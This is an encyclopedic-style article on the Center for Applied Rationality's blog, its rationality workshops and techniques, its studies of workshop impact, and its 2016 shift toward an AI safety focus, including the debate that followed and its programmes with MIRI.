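# The Center for Applied Rationality blog and its turn toward AI risk

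## How CFAR and its blog began, 2012 to autumn 2016

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for thinking and making decisions, mostly at residential workshops of four or five days. It took its name in 2012 and grew out of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). CFAR has kept a blog since 2012. In the early years its staff wrote about procrastination, betting and medical decisions, and later they used the blog mainly for newsletters, fundraising and reports on CFAR's own impact. In December 2016 CFAR announced that it would focus on AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe.

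### A rationality project inside an AI institute

CFAR's founders belonged to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who met online through a shared interest in why human judgement goes wrong. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the community began in about 2007 and centred on two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. LessWrong became its main forum, and 1,195 people answered the site's yearly survey in 2012, according to *2012 Survey Results* (2012). Members used "rationality" in two senses. *The Cognitive Science of Rationality* defines epistemic rationality as forming true beliefs and instrumental rationality as making decisions that serve one's goals.

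Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founding essayist, also worked on AI at the Singularity Institute. He found that people struggled to think clearly about the risk from AI and often dismissed it. Rice and Naik, citing a New York Times article, report in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* that Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to find a way around this. On this account, AI was a concern from the start, and better thinking was partly a way to get people to take it seriously.

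The institute's first attempt was a week-long "minicamp" in May and June 2011, which Salamon advertised as a camp on "Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. A longer "Rationality Boot Camp" followed that summer. When Salamon advertised three more minicamps for 2012, existential risk was no longer in the title.

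The new organisation used the working names "Rationality Group" and "Rationality Org" for a while. In January 2012 Yudkowsky advertised a job writing a rationality curriculum, and nine days later he asked readers to suggest a better name, as the dated list of posts in LessWrong's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* shows. In May the institute announced the chosen name. The corporation was founded in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and became the Center for Applied Rationality on 10 July 2012.

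Four people count as the founders. New York magazine describes Salamon as a mathematician, Andrew Critch as a research scientist and Michael Smith, who also goes by Valentine, as an educator in mathematics and science. The fourth, Julia Galef, had studied statistics and worked as a freelance journalist, according to the EA Forum profile *Julia Galef*. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. All four founders wanted to apply the community's principles to everyday life, but they emphasized different things. Salamon, who had come to rationality through AI, defined it for Kill Screen's *Teach yourself to think more like a computer* as forming accurate beliefs in confusing contexts and achieving one's goals. Galef, CFAR's president until 2016, did much of the public work, giving talks and interviews and making videos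 for online courses in critical thinking. Smith taught people to manage the body's fight-or-flight reflexes. Critch taught classes on habits and wrote advice on using graduate school to do the most good.

In a 2017 report in CFAR's *Updates Archive*, research associate Dan Keys described a "two-part vision" behind the organization's founding. CFAR would train people in rationality, and some of them would then be more likely to work effectively on the world's most important problems. In December 2016, Salamon publicly discussed cause neutrality, the question of how far CFAR itself should say which problems those were.

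### The workshop and two of its techniques

CFAR's main offering was the mainline workshop, a general course open to applicants from any field. CFAR (2025) reports about 60 workshops of 4.5 days each from 2012 to early 2020, and 1,317 alumni. A typical class had 25 people in the early years, although Galef reported 38 at a workshop near Boston in 2015. The full price in 2016 was $3,900, but staff gave discounts or free places to applicants they thought likely to improve the world. In Vice's *The 'Rationality' Workshop That Teaches People to Think More Like Computers*, a participant from autumn 2015 described five days in a cramped hostel with about three dozen others, most of them young technology workers. She said she had tried for years to take up swimming without lasting more than a couple of weeks, and now swam two or three times a week.

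On the opening evening participants wrote a "bugs list" of problems in their own lives, and later classes drew on it so that everyone practised on something real, as CFAR's *Sample Schedule* explains. The next morning began with the inner simulator. This is CFAR's name for the mind's capacity to picture a situation and produce an expectation without deliberate reasoning. Suppose that someone feels confident of finishing a project by Thursday. The technique goes like this:

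1. Picture Thursday night, with the project unfinished.
2. Notice how surprising that feels. If the honest answer is "not very", the original confidence was too high.
3. Ask what most probably went wrong, and change the plan to prevent it.
4. Picture the new plan failing, and go on repairing it until failure would come as a real surprise.

CFAR calls the full loop "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law.

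The second technique, the trigger-action plan, is meant for good intentions that people fail to act on. Psychologists call it an implementation intention. A person chooses a behaviour, finds a concrete event that already happens at the right moment, and attaches to it an action small enough to do at once. They then imagine the pair repeatedly until the event brings the action to mind. "I will swim more" becomes "when I close my laptop on Tuesday, I pick up my swimming bag". A trigger such as "when I have time" is useless because nothing marks the moment. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global 2018 CFAR Workshop* (2018), a transcript of a later class on these plans, the instructor warned students against collecting techniques like items on a checklist. He said that people who did this tended to stop improving early.

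### The early blog

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, wrote the first posts. The archive opens on 28 July 2012 with his "Better Rationality Might Have Saved Steve Jobs", about how Jobs resisted standard treatment for nine months for a form of pancreatic cancer with a high survival rate. That November, he and the independent researcher Gwern Branwen compared forecasters of the American election by their Brier scores, which penalise the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. In May 2013 he added "How to Beat Procrastination" and "How to Be Happy", which draws on his two years of reading about the science of happiness after a mostly unhappy life.

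Leah Libresco wrote more often and in a lighter tone. In April and May 2013 she ran a series on the Rationality Checklist, a list of mental habits that Salamon, Yudkowsky and others wrote for the minicamps. In *Checklist of Rationality Habits*, Salamon called it a personal shopping list of habits and warned against using it to score how rational anyone was. Readers of CFAR's *Rationality Checklist* mark when they last used each habit, from "never" to "today / yesterday". CFAR's *Checklist of Rationality Habits* (2012) illustrates the first habit, noticing confusion, with a traveller who believes a flight leaves on Thursday and on Tuesday comes across something that does not fit. Libresco received 283 responses to a survey version from newsletter readers who chose to reply, so their answers are weak evidence about anyone else. Her posts took the habits one at a time and covered arguing for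 a side instead of weighing new data, flinching away from a thought, reacting to bad news, and asking for examples.

Galef's best-known post of the period, "3 ways CFAR has changed my perspective on rationality", appeared in September 2013. It was also posted on LessWrong as *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*. She wrote that CFAR and LessWrong agreed on a good deal, including the psychology of biases and Bayesian probability, the mathematics of adjusting beliefs to new evidence. But her view of rationality had moved away from the one most common on the forum after a year and a half of trying out hundreds of versions of techniques on people.

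Later that month CFAR tested one of its own techniques, the surprise check from its inner simulator class. CFAR's *Surprise as a Cue to Probability* describes the test. Staff asked 101 people to estimate probabilities about Americans' lives and values, such as how likely a conservative aged 18 to 29 is to have a tattoo. The true answers came from Pew Research Center survey data. A control group only gave estimates. A second group first imagined meeting such a person and said how surprised they would be to learn of a tattoo. A third group answered that question and also its opposite, how surprised they would be to learn that the person had no tattoo.

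Neither version of the check made the estimates more accurate. The group that imagined only the tattoo gave higher probabilities than the others on all 13 questions. CFAR concluded that picturing an outcome may make it seem more likely, so the one-sided check could itself add bias. Guessing at strangers' tattoos is very different from judging one's own deadlines, so the result doesn't show that the technique fails. It is still an awkward finding for a method that CFAR was teaching, and CFAR deserves credit for publishing it. In the post, CFAR promised an ongoing series and said it would publish every result, whether or not it was exciting. CFAR ran a second experiment, but the archive contains no report of it.

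No title or opening line in the blog's archive between July 2012 and November 2016 mentions AI. Posts explained loss aversion using Go stones that Libresco mistook for sweets on the office kitchen counter, and described a film that motivated a staff member, Kenzi Amodei, to go to the gym fifty times in five months. But the blog poorly reflected CFAR's other work. In July 2015, CFAR ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI, which Salamon advertised on LessWrong.

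### What the workshops did for people

CFAR charged thousands of dollars for its course and also asked for donations, so it had reason to find out whether the course worked. In summer 2012 it ran a small randomised trial of about 50 people. It chose at random which applicants could attend, and surveyed everyone before the workshops and again about a year later. Those who attended gained on short measures of emotional stability and of general self-efficacy, the sense that one can handle problems. Keys (2015), in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, advised caution because a small sample and many outcomes make false positives more likely and inflate the effects found. CFAR had also scored interviews for the quality of people's reasoning, but dropped the scores because they were unreliable. It did not write up the trial in full for years because it thought the trial was too small to be informative, and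 later called that a mistake.

Keys's own study was larger but had no control group. For that, CFAR would have had to make people who wanted to attend a workshop wait a year. He surveyed 196 people shortly before workshops held from February 2014 to April 2015, and 135 of them (69%) answered again, on average 361 days later. He expressed each change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely participants' scores varied before the workshop. The results for some of his 24 measures are below.

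| Measure | Change, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | yes |
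| Growth mindset | 0.07 | no |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

CFAR still gives the life satisfaction figure on its website. The rise of 0.17 is small, enough to take a person from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile, and it only just passed the usual significance test. With 24 measures, about one would be expected to pass by chance alone. Thirteen passed, far too many to be chance, so something about these people, or about how they answered surveys, had changed.

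It is harder to say whether the workshop caused the gains. Keys himself considered four doubts. First, people were rating themselves, and the workshop had taught them which answers were admirable, so he put less trust in the reports of planning for obstacles and of helpful emotions, which belong to the two largest effects in the table. Second, the people who never replied may have gained less. If they gained nothing, every effect shrinks by about a third, and the effect on life satisfaction falls to 0.12. But when CFAR followed up with people from two workshops until 88% had answered, their average gain matched that of the whole sample. Third, people might have been improving anyway, although those who waited longest between surveys had not gained more than the rest. Fourth, some may have signed up at a low point and then recovered. Keys had little evidence against this beyond a poll of five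 colleagues, who guessed on average that people arrived at a very slightly high point. A control group would have addressed the last two doubts far better than these checks did.

The study provides less evidence about accurate thinking. Keys tried to measure four reasoning errors, but three did not show up reliably in the sample even before the workshop. The test for the fourth was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, Anne is looking at George, Jack is married, and George is not. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but one has to consider both cases to see it. Before the workshop, 34% answered correctly, compared with 43% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

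This gap concerned some supporters. In *CFAR*, Hoffman offered to donate if CFAR ran three more online experiments on techniques for accurate belief and an in-person randomised trial of one such technique. Keys said that his study had not focused on people's beliefs or on their effect on the world, so the second half of the founding vision had gone unmeasured. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, partly to improve CFAR's competence. In *Metrics and Milestones*, CFAR staff committed to devising, within six months of a grant, clear measures of how well they were "pointing competent people at important problems".

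### Double crux

The last post before the change of mission, on 28 November 2016, was instructor Duncan Sabien's long account of double crux, a method for two people who disagree. Staff already used it among themselves, and it had made them rethink much of the curriculum. A crux is a belief on which another belief depends. In Sabien's *Double Crux* (2016), one person believes A and the other believes not-A, and together they look for a shared crux, a statement B about which they also disagree. The first person would give up A if B proved false, and the second would accept A if B proved true. Evidence about B, whether for or against, will then bring them closer to agreement.

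Sabien's example is school uniforms. Carried a little further than he takes it, with two parents, the five steps run as follows.

1. **Find a disagreement.** One parent thinks that pupils of about twelve should wear uniforms, and the other thinks that they should not.
2. **Make it concrete.** They define their terms and choose a specific case: should this school require uniforms next year?
3. **Look for the double crux.** Each separately lists the beliefs that hold up his or her view, and they compare lists. The first parent thinks that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor children to judge one another by their clothes. The second thinks this is wishful, but would support uniforms if it were true.
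4. **Check that it is real.** Each imagines losing the argument about clothes. If the first parent finds that she would still want uniforms, for the sake of discipline, they have not found her crux and go back a step.
5. **Repeat.** "Judging one another" is still vague, so they look for something underneath it that they can check, such as whether teasing about clothes fell at similar schools that brought in uniforms.

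Sabien counts finding B as progress even before anyone settles it, because the two now agree on what the answer depends on. To use the method, each person must be able to think "I might be the one who is wrong", assume good faith, believe that the question has a true answer, and be curious about it or at least about the other person. Keys thought the method suited disagreements such as one between two founders over where their company should put its effort.

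Sabien admitted that step three was the weak point. CFAR could not yet say how people find their cruxes, and some people have no single crux, because their belief rests on, say, eight considerations, any five of which would be enough to support it. His evidence for the method was experience, not a trial. One LessWrong commenter on *Double Crux* suspected that the crux itself contributed little and that the benefit came from giving people something to do other than try to win. This objection is fair, and only a comparison with another cooperative way of arguing could answer it. Sabien nonetheless had high hopes for using the method on weighty, tangled subjects, and the example he gave was existential risk.

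## The announcement of a focus on AI safety, December 2016

Five days after Sabien's post on double crux, CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety, which Salamon explained in three statements. *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), posted on LessWrong on 3 December 2016, gave the short version. A week later, *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* (2016) only linked to a longer text on CFAR's mission page. In *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016), dated 12 December, Salamon replied to people who had come to her with worries. CFAR's updates archive lists no post for any of the three, so someone who followed CFAR only through its blog could easily have missed the news.

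Salamon wrote that CFAR had spent the past few months looking for a simple, clear mission and trying to become an organisation that actually worked. Her model was the Singularity Institute under Muehlhauser, which had replaced chaos with a structure people could understand.

Some readers found the mission page hard to understand. Under Salamon's link, the commenter owencb called the text extremely jargon-heavy and picked out nine phrases from its first few paragraphs, including "original seeing" and "thinker/doer". Another reader noticed that the second bullet point used "existential risk" and "AI safety" without defining them, and Salamon agreed to add links. owencb felt the page was more like Salamon's thoughts on CFAR's identity than a mission statement, and guessed at a one-sentence version: CFAR wants to develop a community with high standards of reasoning, at least part of which works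 on reducing existential risk from AI. CFAR has since rewritten the page. CFAR's current *Mission* mentions AI once, between bioengineered weapons and climate change in a list of the coming century's problems.

### The argument for the new focus

Salamon began by saying that she roughly accepted the picture in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and thought general AI would be enormously important if anyone ever invented it. She wanted an "existential win", meaning that humanity creates a stable, positive future. CFAR had looked for a highly competent group that already had the problem under control and had found none.

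Salamon thought that winning more supporters, the usual approach for a group worried about a neglected danger, would not help much. Making AI safe is a research problem, and in her view nobody yet held an opinion about it that would solve the problem if others adopted it. The obstacle, she thought, was "our collective epistemology", meaning how well people form and test beliefs together. The mission page contrasted AI safety with physics and running a laundromat, where results have tested the basic methods and a newcomer can get right answers by deferring to people who know the field.

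So CFAR would try to improve thinking among the fairly small number of people tackling existential risk. Salamon named three groups:

- graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI and machine learning who cared about the problem and wanted to think better;
- students and others in effective altruism who were choosing careers that would do the most good;
- "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how thinking succeeds, even on a subject as confusing as AI safety.

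She suspected that these people offered the largest gain in humanity's odds of survival per dollar CFAR spent, and added that this was partly a statement about CFAR.

She asserted without much support that poor reasoning, more than a shortage of money or staff, was slowing down safety research, and that CFAR could do something about it. Her argument depends on both claims. Keys's study the year before had not shown that the workshops improved reasoning.

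A commenter under *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* asked whether people who know a lot about AI are likely to lack rationality at all. Another replied that learning about AI takes raw intelligence and a certain kind of curiosity, and that plenty of very intelligent people hardly ever examine their own thinking. A third told a story that shows experts do not always apply what they know. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, known for studying the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take, was leading a team that wrote teaching materials on judgement. Its members guessed that they would finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. The story also raises a problem for CFAR, and someone quickly asked why a class would help anyone else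 if Kahneman could not escape the fallacy. The best answer in the thread was that training might make people less prone to the error without making them immune. That is plausible, but CFAR had no measurements to support it.

### Brier boosting

Salamon summed up the approach as "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting". Signal-boosting means spreading a message, as in outreach and awareness campaigns. She admitted that CFAR was somewhat tempted to promote its own favourite models of AI strategy this way. It would instead spread general thinking skills to make people's beliefs more accurate, whatever those beliefs turned out to be.

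The name comes from the Brier score, which Muehlhauser and Branwen had used to compare election forecasters in 2012. For a single forecast the score is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. To score many forecasts, one adds up or averages the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who was certain and wrong scores 1.

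A lower score is therefore better, and the commenter JonahSinick pointed out that "boosting" suggests the wrong direction. He also had a more serious complaint. Suppose that four people forecast the same event, and it happens. The table gives their Brier scores and their logarithmic scores, which many forecasters use instead. The logarithmic score is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better.

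| Probability given to the event | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 6.64 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 19.93 |

The second forecast is only slightly worse than the first, and its Brier score is worse by 0.11. The fourth forecast is far worse than the third, because it assigns the event a probability ten thousand times lower. Yet its Brier score is only about 0.02 higher, since the score cannot exceed 1 and the third forecast's is already close to that. The logarithmic score worsens by one point each time the probability halves, so the gap is 0.32 between the first two forecasts and 13.29 between the last two.

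JonahSinick's other example was a basketball player who takes three free throws and makes them all. One observer gives each throw a probability of 0.9 and gets a total Brier score of 3 × 0.1², or 0.03. A second observer holds the same beliefs but states the forecast as a single probability of 0.9³, or 0.729, that all three go in, and gets a score of 0.271², or about 0.073. Logarithmic scoring gives both observers 0.456, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

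The logarithmic score has its own drawback, since anyone who gives zero probability to something that happens gets an infinitely bad result. Still, the complaint is relevant to existential risk, where people often disagree over whether a catastrophe has a chance of one in a hundred or one in a million, a difference that barely affects the Brier score. Salamon replied that the name was just a pun. She meant only that improving people's accuracy is better than promoting almost any particular view. Another commenter, sarahconstantin, observed that helping people to find the truth without telling them what to believe was already called the Socratic method.

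### What CFAR kept of cause neutrality

Several people who approached Salamon after the first post agreed with her that AI safety was incredibly important. They wanted CFAR to stay cause-neutral for that reason, since a neutral organisation could bring in people whom an open focus on AI would put off. In *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, she distinguished the things people might want from cause neutrality and said which CFAR would provide.

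CFAR promised to give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if staff thought some of it was misleading or likely to lead to the wrong conclusion. One commenter gave the example of a libertarian asking a social democrat about government policy. The social democrat could share only the evidence for her own side, everything relevant she knows, or whatever a libertarian would find credible. CFAR's promise rules out the first option. CFAR also promised to introduce students to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint and let them develop their own values and arguments, whichever side they ended up on.

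Her most general promise was to cooperate with each student's "extrapolated volition", roughly what that person would want after learning more and thinking longer. In practice, this gave CFAR a test for its methods, which was whether they would work just as well if students understood them. A workshop that quietly steered people towards AI careers would fail that test, because the steering would work only if they didn't notice it.

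Salamon wrote that CFAR and its staff would not act as though they had no views, and that CFAR would not give every use of rationality equal weight or aim its workshops evenly at everyone. CFAR was too small, she wrote, and would miss its best opportunities by trying to serve everyone equally. If AI safety was the aim, she argued, CFAR had to identify and seek out people who could train with it and who would affect AI safety more if they had better thinking skills.

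General workshops would continue, at least for the time being. In the comments on her first post, Salamon wrote that she expected them to get less direct attention but probably about as much development time as before. She valued an independent rationality community where different people do different things. She also said that CFAR still needed the workshop fees for part of its budget.

### The objections

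The longest criticism came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 minicamps. He had hoped to see rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympians, and was disappointed to find, five years later, some reasonably happy families and a couple of research institutes. His main worry, set out under *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, was about CFAR's methods. He argued that if CFAR officially treated AI risk as the most important cause, and its staff spent their working days and most of their free time with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to find and teach ways of reasoning that led to that conclusion. Even if everyone stayed honest, people who cared most about AI might think alike in other ways, and CFAR would never learn what people who thought differently could have taught it.

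Salamon's promises cover what CFAR tells its students and how it treats them. They don't address the lawyer's second point, about who attends, and CFAR had just announced that it would select participants more narrowly. Continuing the general workshops answered that point better, for as long as CFAR ran them. Years later, Salamon herself criticised the effect of the AI focus on CFAR's workshops.

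The lawyer also asked how CFAR would know whether it was succeeding. Anyone can check the average global temperature, and a group that works against nuclear proliferation for ten years without securing a warhead knows it is failing. Progress on AI risk has no such clear measure, and only technical experts could judge it. If CFAR trained the best of those experts and they came to see it as a source of wisdom, he doubted that many could still tell it that it had failed.

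Some replied that a problem can be important enough to work on even without good feedback. Another commenter thought there had already been very credible progress. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had held a conference for leading AI researchers and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who then pledged $10 million to AI safety. According to this commenter, the institute's leaders had attended CFAR, and CFAR had inspired many of its volunteers. This is an odd argument for the new mission, because CFAR still presented itself as cause-neutral at the time, and a large donation adds support, which by Salamon's own argument was not what AI safety lacked most. A reader of the mission statement asked what had come of CFAR's earlier workshops for machine learning researchers and on AI safety strategy, and got no answer in the thread.

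Other people did not want to be around AI safety. Someone who had really enjoyed the May workshop commented on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that they had gone partly because CFAR was, or at least appeared to be, separate from MIRI. This person was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work and dreaded being taken for one of "the basilisk people", a reference to a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to create it. At least two donors said that they would stop giving or probably would, while another intended to continue. Salamon's refusal to hide CFAR's views was in effect her reply to these objections. If CFAR had kept such people by looking neutral, they would have stayed under a false impression and could reasonably have resented it later. One supporter was less troubled by the loss and thought that a smaller intake more relevant to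 AI safety might be an improvement.

As a compromise, a commenter on the first post proposed that a new organisation work on reasoning about AI while CFAR kept its name and general purpose. Effective altruism had a precedent in the Open Philanthropy Project, which had split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell without replacing it. Salamon guessed that there was not enough money or staff to run a good separate rationality organisation. She said Galef was about to launch a small spinoff, Convergence, to lead double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia. It would operate under CFAR for the time being and take no position on AI. The commenter welcomed this but thought Convergence too specialised to solve the problem. The commenter added that a split would be easier early than late, and that money, even if tight in 2016, would probably not stay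 tight for many years.

Another commenter on the same post suggested a way to find out what CFAR would lose by specialising. Two copies of CFAR with the same staff would work for two years without sharing anything, one on rationality in general and the other on AI safety. Each would then write a curriculum for the other's students. If the general organisation wrote the better course for AI researchers, the focus on AI would have held back the work it was meant to serve. Nobody could run this experiment with one small nonprofit, but in principle its results could settle the dispute.

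The lawyer accepted special courses for AI researchers but objected to CFAR devoting all of its effort to AI safety instead of half. He thought the change would add a couple of seminars a quarter and lose everyone else's ideas. In reply, a commenter offered the most interesting defence of the change, which was that it would help people coordinate. Suppose one person will leave a job to start a safety project only if a second person joins, and the second will join only if sure that the first is serious. Each needs to know that the other is committed, and also to know that the other knows it. An openly dedicated group gives its members this common knowledge, so they can plan around one another's plans. If CFAR kept presenting itself as roughly neutral, the commenter argued, nobody could count on the others being committed. An open commitment might also persuade outsiders to take the cause more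 seriously.

The benefit is real but hard to estimate, as the commenter admitted. A special programme for committed people could provide much of it without changing the mission of CFAR as a whole. The benefit is also in tension with Salamon's promise to let students' arguments go wherever they lead. The more people in a group plan around one another's dedication to AI safety, the harder it becomes for any of them to conclude that they were wrong about it.

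### Whether it was a change

Some readers doubted that the focus was new. One commenter on *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* wondered whether AI had been CFAR's "endgame all along", revealed now because CFAR had "built a base of people who like them". A former donor had long suspected that CFAR was biased in the causes it pushed.

Salamon's first post had "new focus" in its title, but she wrote that CFAR had long planned partly by working backwards from AI safety, and she promised to discuss later how much of a change this was. After talking to visitors at an open house that day, she added a note that began "Even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety" and reassured people that CFAR would still develop rationality more broadly. She deleted the note after a commenter objected that such framing mattered a great deal, even if CFAR's activities stayed the same.

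The best evidence is a footnote to *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. In it, Salamon wrote that Galef and Smith had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral rationality organisation, and that she had "goofed this up", most notably with the two of them. She put most failures of this kind down to poor planning rather than scheming, and compared them to telling a friend that a project will be done by Tuesday and then not doing it. Her account of her own conduct deserves some caution, but it is an admission against her interest, and it counts against the idea that all four founders shared a secret plan, since two of them had signed up for something else. Salamon had come to rationality through AI, so the aim was not new to her. In December 2016 her reason for the work became CFAR's official one, and CFAR began to use it to decide whom to seek out.

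She was not satisfied with that description either. On 16 December, Zolayvar (2016) posted the claim on the discussion site Arbital, in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, that CFAR had recently revised this mission to focus partly on AI safety. Salamon answered that she wanted a button for marking a question as wrong. The mission she had in mind was rationality "for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and she considered this totally different. She presumably meant that CFAR would help most with existential risk by following good thinking wherever it led, without slanting it to favour that cause. She added that she had not yet worked out how to say it clearly, and asked for help.

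## Programmes for AI researchers, ties to MIRI and a thinner blog, 2017 to 2020

CFAR was already running courses that suited its new mission before Salamon stated it. In July 2015 it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week course for prospective AI safety researchers that MIRI paid for. The 2017 edition was called the AI Summer Fellows Program. CFAR also ran a Workshop on AI Safety Strategy and, in September 2016, a course for machine learning researchers. In 2018 it added a series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS).

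### Who came and what they learned

The summer programme suited people who already cared about AI safety but had not committed to it. Scott Garrabrant, a doctoral student in mathematics, had made progress on some of MIRI's research problems before he attended in 2015, and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral job. In *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, CFAR (2017) quotes him saying the programme surrounded him with people who got him excited about MIRI. He finished his doctorate in five months instead of a year and joined MIRI that December. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic, had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. The programme persuaded him to start at once. He also said his research benefited from CFAR techniques, including double crux, trigger-action plans and goal factoring (listing the goals an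 activity serves and looking for better ways to meet each one).

AIRCS recruited more widely. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four-day workshops at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, California, for people from communities whose style of thinking seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programmers, who build software out of mathematical functions. The classes mixed rationality material with AI forecasting, different people's views of where the technical problems lie, and possible paths for research. Most of the staff came from MIRI and CFAR. The workshops were free and the organisers covered flights from anywhere in the world, whereas a mainline workshop cost $3,900 at full price. CFAR and MIRI held the first AIRCS workshop in February 2018 and seven more that year, according to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

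### A workshop that was also a job interview

A former postdoctoral researcher from France, whom commenters on his post call Arthur, attended AIRCS while applying for an internship at MIRI. In *AIRCS Workshop*, he writes that he told his interviewer early on that he was not convinced MIRI's work was important, and that MIRI had a strong incentive to be persuasive whether or not it was right. The interviewer didn't seem to mind. MIRI paid him to do a two-day programming test and invited him to California to meet him before deciding.

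There Arthur joined about 20 other participants. Several classes asked people to practise on a real problem. One of his biggest problems was that he had no salary, and the person teaching him to solve it might also help decide whether he got one. The group spent a good deal of time on circling, an exercise in which people try to put into words what they are feeling as they talk. Another participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be discussing AI. Arthur asked staff why they thought AI had even a 2% chance of destroying all life within a century. One replied that general AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away, which did not convince him. He left without knowing what anyone could concretely do about AI safety, and half a week later MIRI turned him down.

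Arthur also admits to holding back. He never asked why MIRI wanted to hire developers, although he had hoped to find out. He told the recruiter that the workshop would be easier if he knew he had not got the job, then quickly added that he wasn't asking, which he says was dishonest. Salamon had argued for the AI focus on the grounds that people needed to think better together about AI, but Arthur, a sceptic, had a financial reason to keep some of his thoughts to himself at AIRCS.

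The recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, replied in the comments on *AIRCS Workshop* that Arthur had misinterpreted several people. He confirmed that the workshop had settled the decision. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in immediately, but invited him as a gamble because Arthur was very able. He agreed that the situation was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better. Salamon replied that AIRCS was partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, but that she was also pleased when people went to other safety organisations or found that the field did not suit them. Another commenter thought that most people at such events minded the hiring less than Arthur had. Arthur said he had appreciated coming.

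Some people attended many of the workshops. Edward Kmett, a prominent functional programmer who had worked with MIRI for about 16 months, said he had been to perhaps eight to ten, partly to learn how to discuss AI safety with other programmers.

### The case studies

In January 2017 CFAR published its first detailed evidence that its courses helped with existential risk. It profiled three organisations and several individuals, and asked alumni to guess what they would have done without CFAR. Most of the staff at MIRI, which then had six research fellows, had attended a CFAR workshop. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, told CFAR that 5 to 10% of MIRI's research output was due to what staff had gained from CFAR.

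The researchers differed on how much CFAR had influenced their joining MIRI. Garrabrant thought he would most likely have joined anyway, half a year later. Jessica Taylor, who led one of MIRI's two research agendas, estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire estimated that CFAR had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, but did not expect to be well calibrated on such questions. Taylor and LaVictoire had both attended general workshops, so CFAR was already supplying MIRI with researchers without a special programme.

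The other two organisations were the Future of Life Institute, where four of the five founders were CFAR alumni, and Arbital, where all four team members were. Stephanie Zolayvar of Arbital guessed that without CFAR she would still be a Google engineer in Seattle, giving part of her salary to charity.

These stories are specific enough to be believable, and several people gave CFAR only modest credit. But CFAR chose people who had gone on to work it admired, so the stories can't show how often a workshop had such an effect. CFAR's influence is also hard to separate from that of the community around it. Ben Hoffman, who wrote about effective altruism and AI, said CFAR was directly responsible for about 20% of the changes in his thinking and the wider rationality community for another 40%. Unnamed (2017) posted a link to the case studies on LessWrong, which drew one comment, from a reader who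 was updating "very slightly" towards believing that CFAR had a large impact.

### The impact report

Keys tried to count the effects across all alumni in the "CFAR 2017 Impact Report", published that December. CFAR (2017) had surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and again in June 2017, asking whether they now did more good and what CFAR had to do with it. Staff then read the answers and counted someone as having an "increase in expected impact" if all three of these were true:

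- the person's current path was high-impact, or the person was taking concrete steps towards such a path;
- it was substantially better than the old path;
- CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

For donors, the minimum was $5,000 to effective charities, or a plan to give 5% of income. Of 894 alumni, 159 qualified, or 18%.

| Main kind of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| Steps towards a technical AI safety career, with no job in the field yet | 28 |
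| Other careers in effective altruism | 27 |
| Effective altruism or AI organisations | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| MIRI | 15 |
| CFAR and its summer camps | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

The total could be too low or too high. About half of the alumni did not answer, and about a quarter of those who did gave too little information to judge, so CFAR may have missed people. But it also counted 28 people for AI safety careers they had not yet begun, and 13 for working with CFAR itself or its camps.

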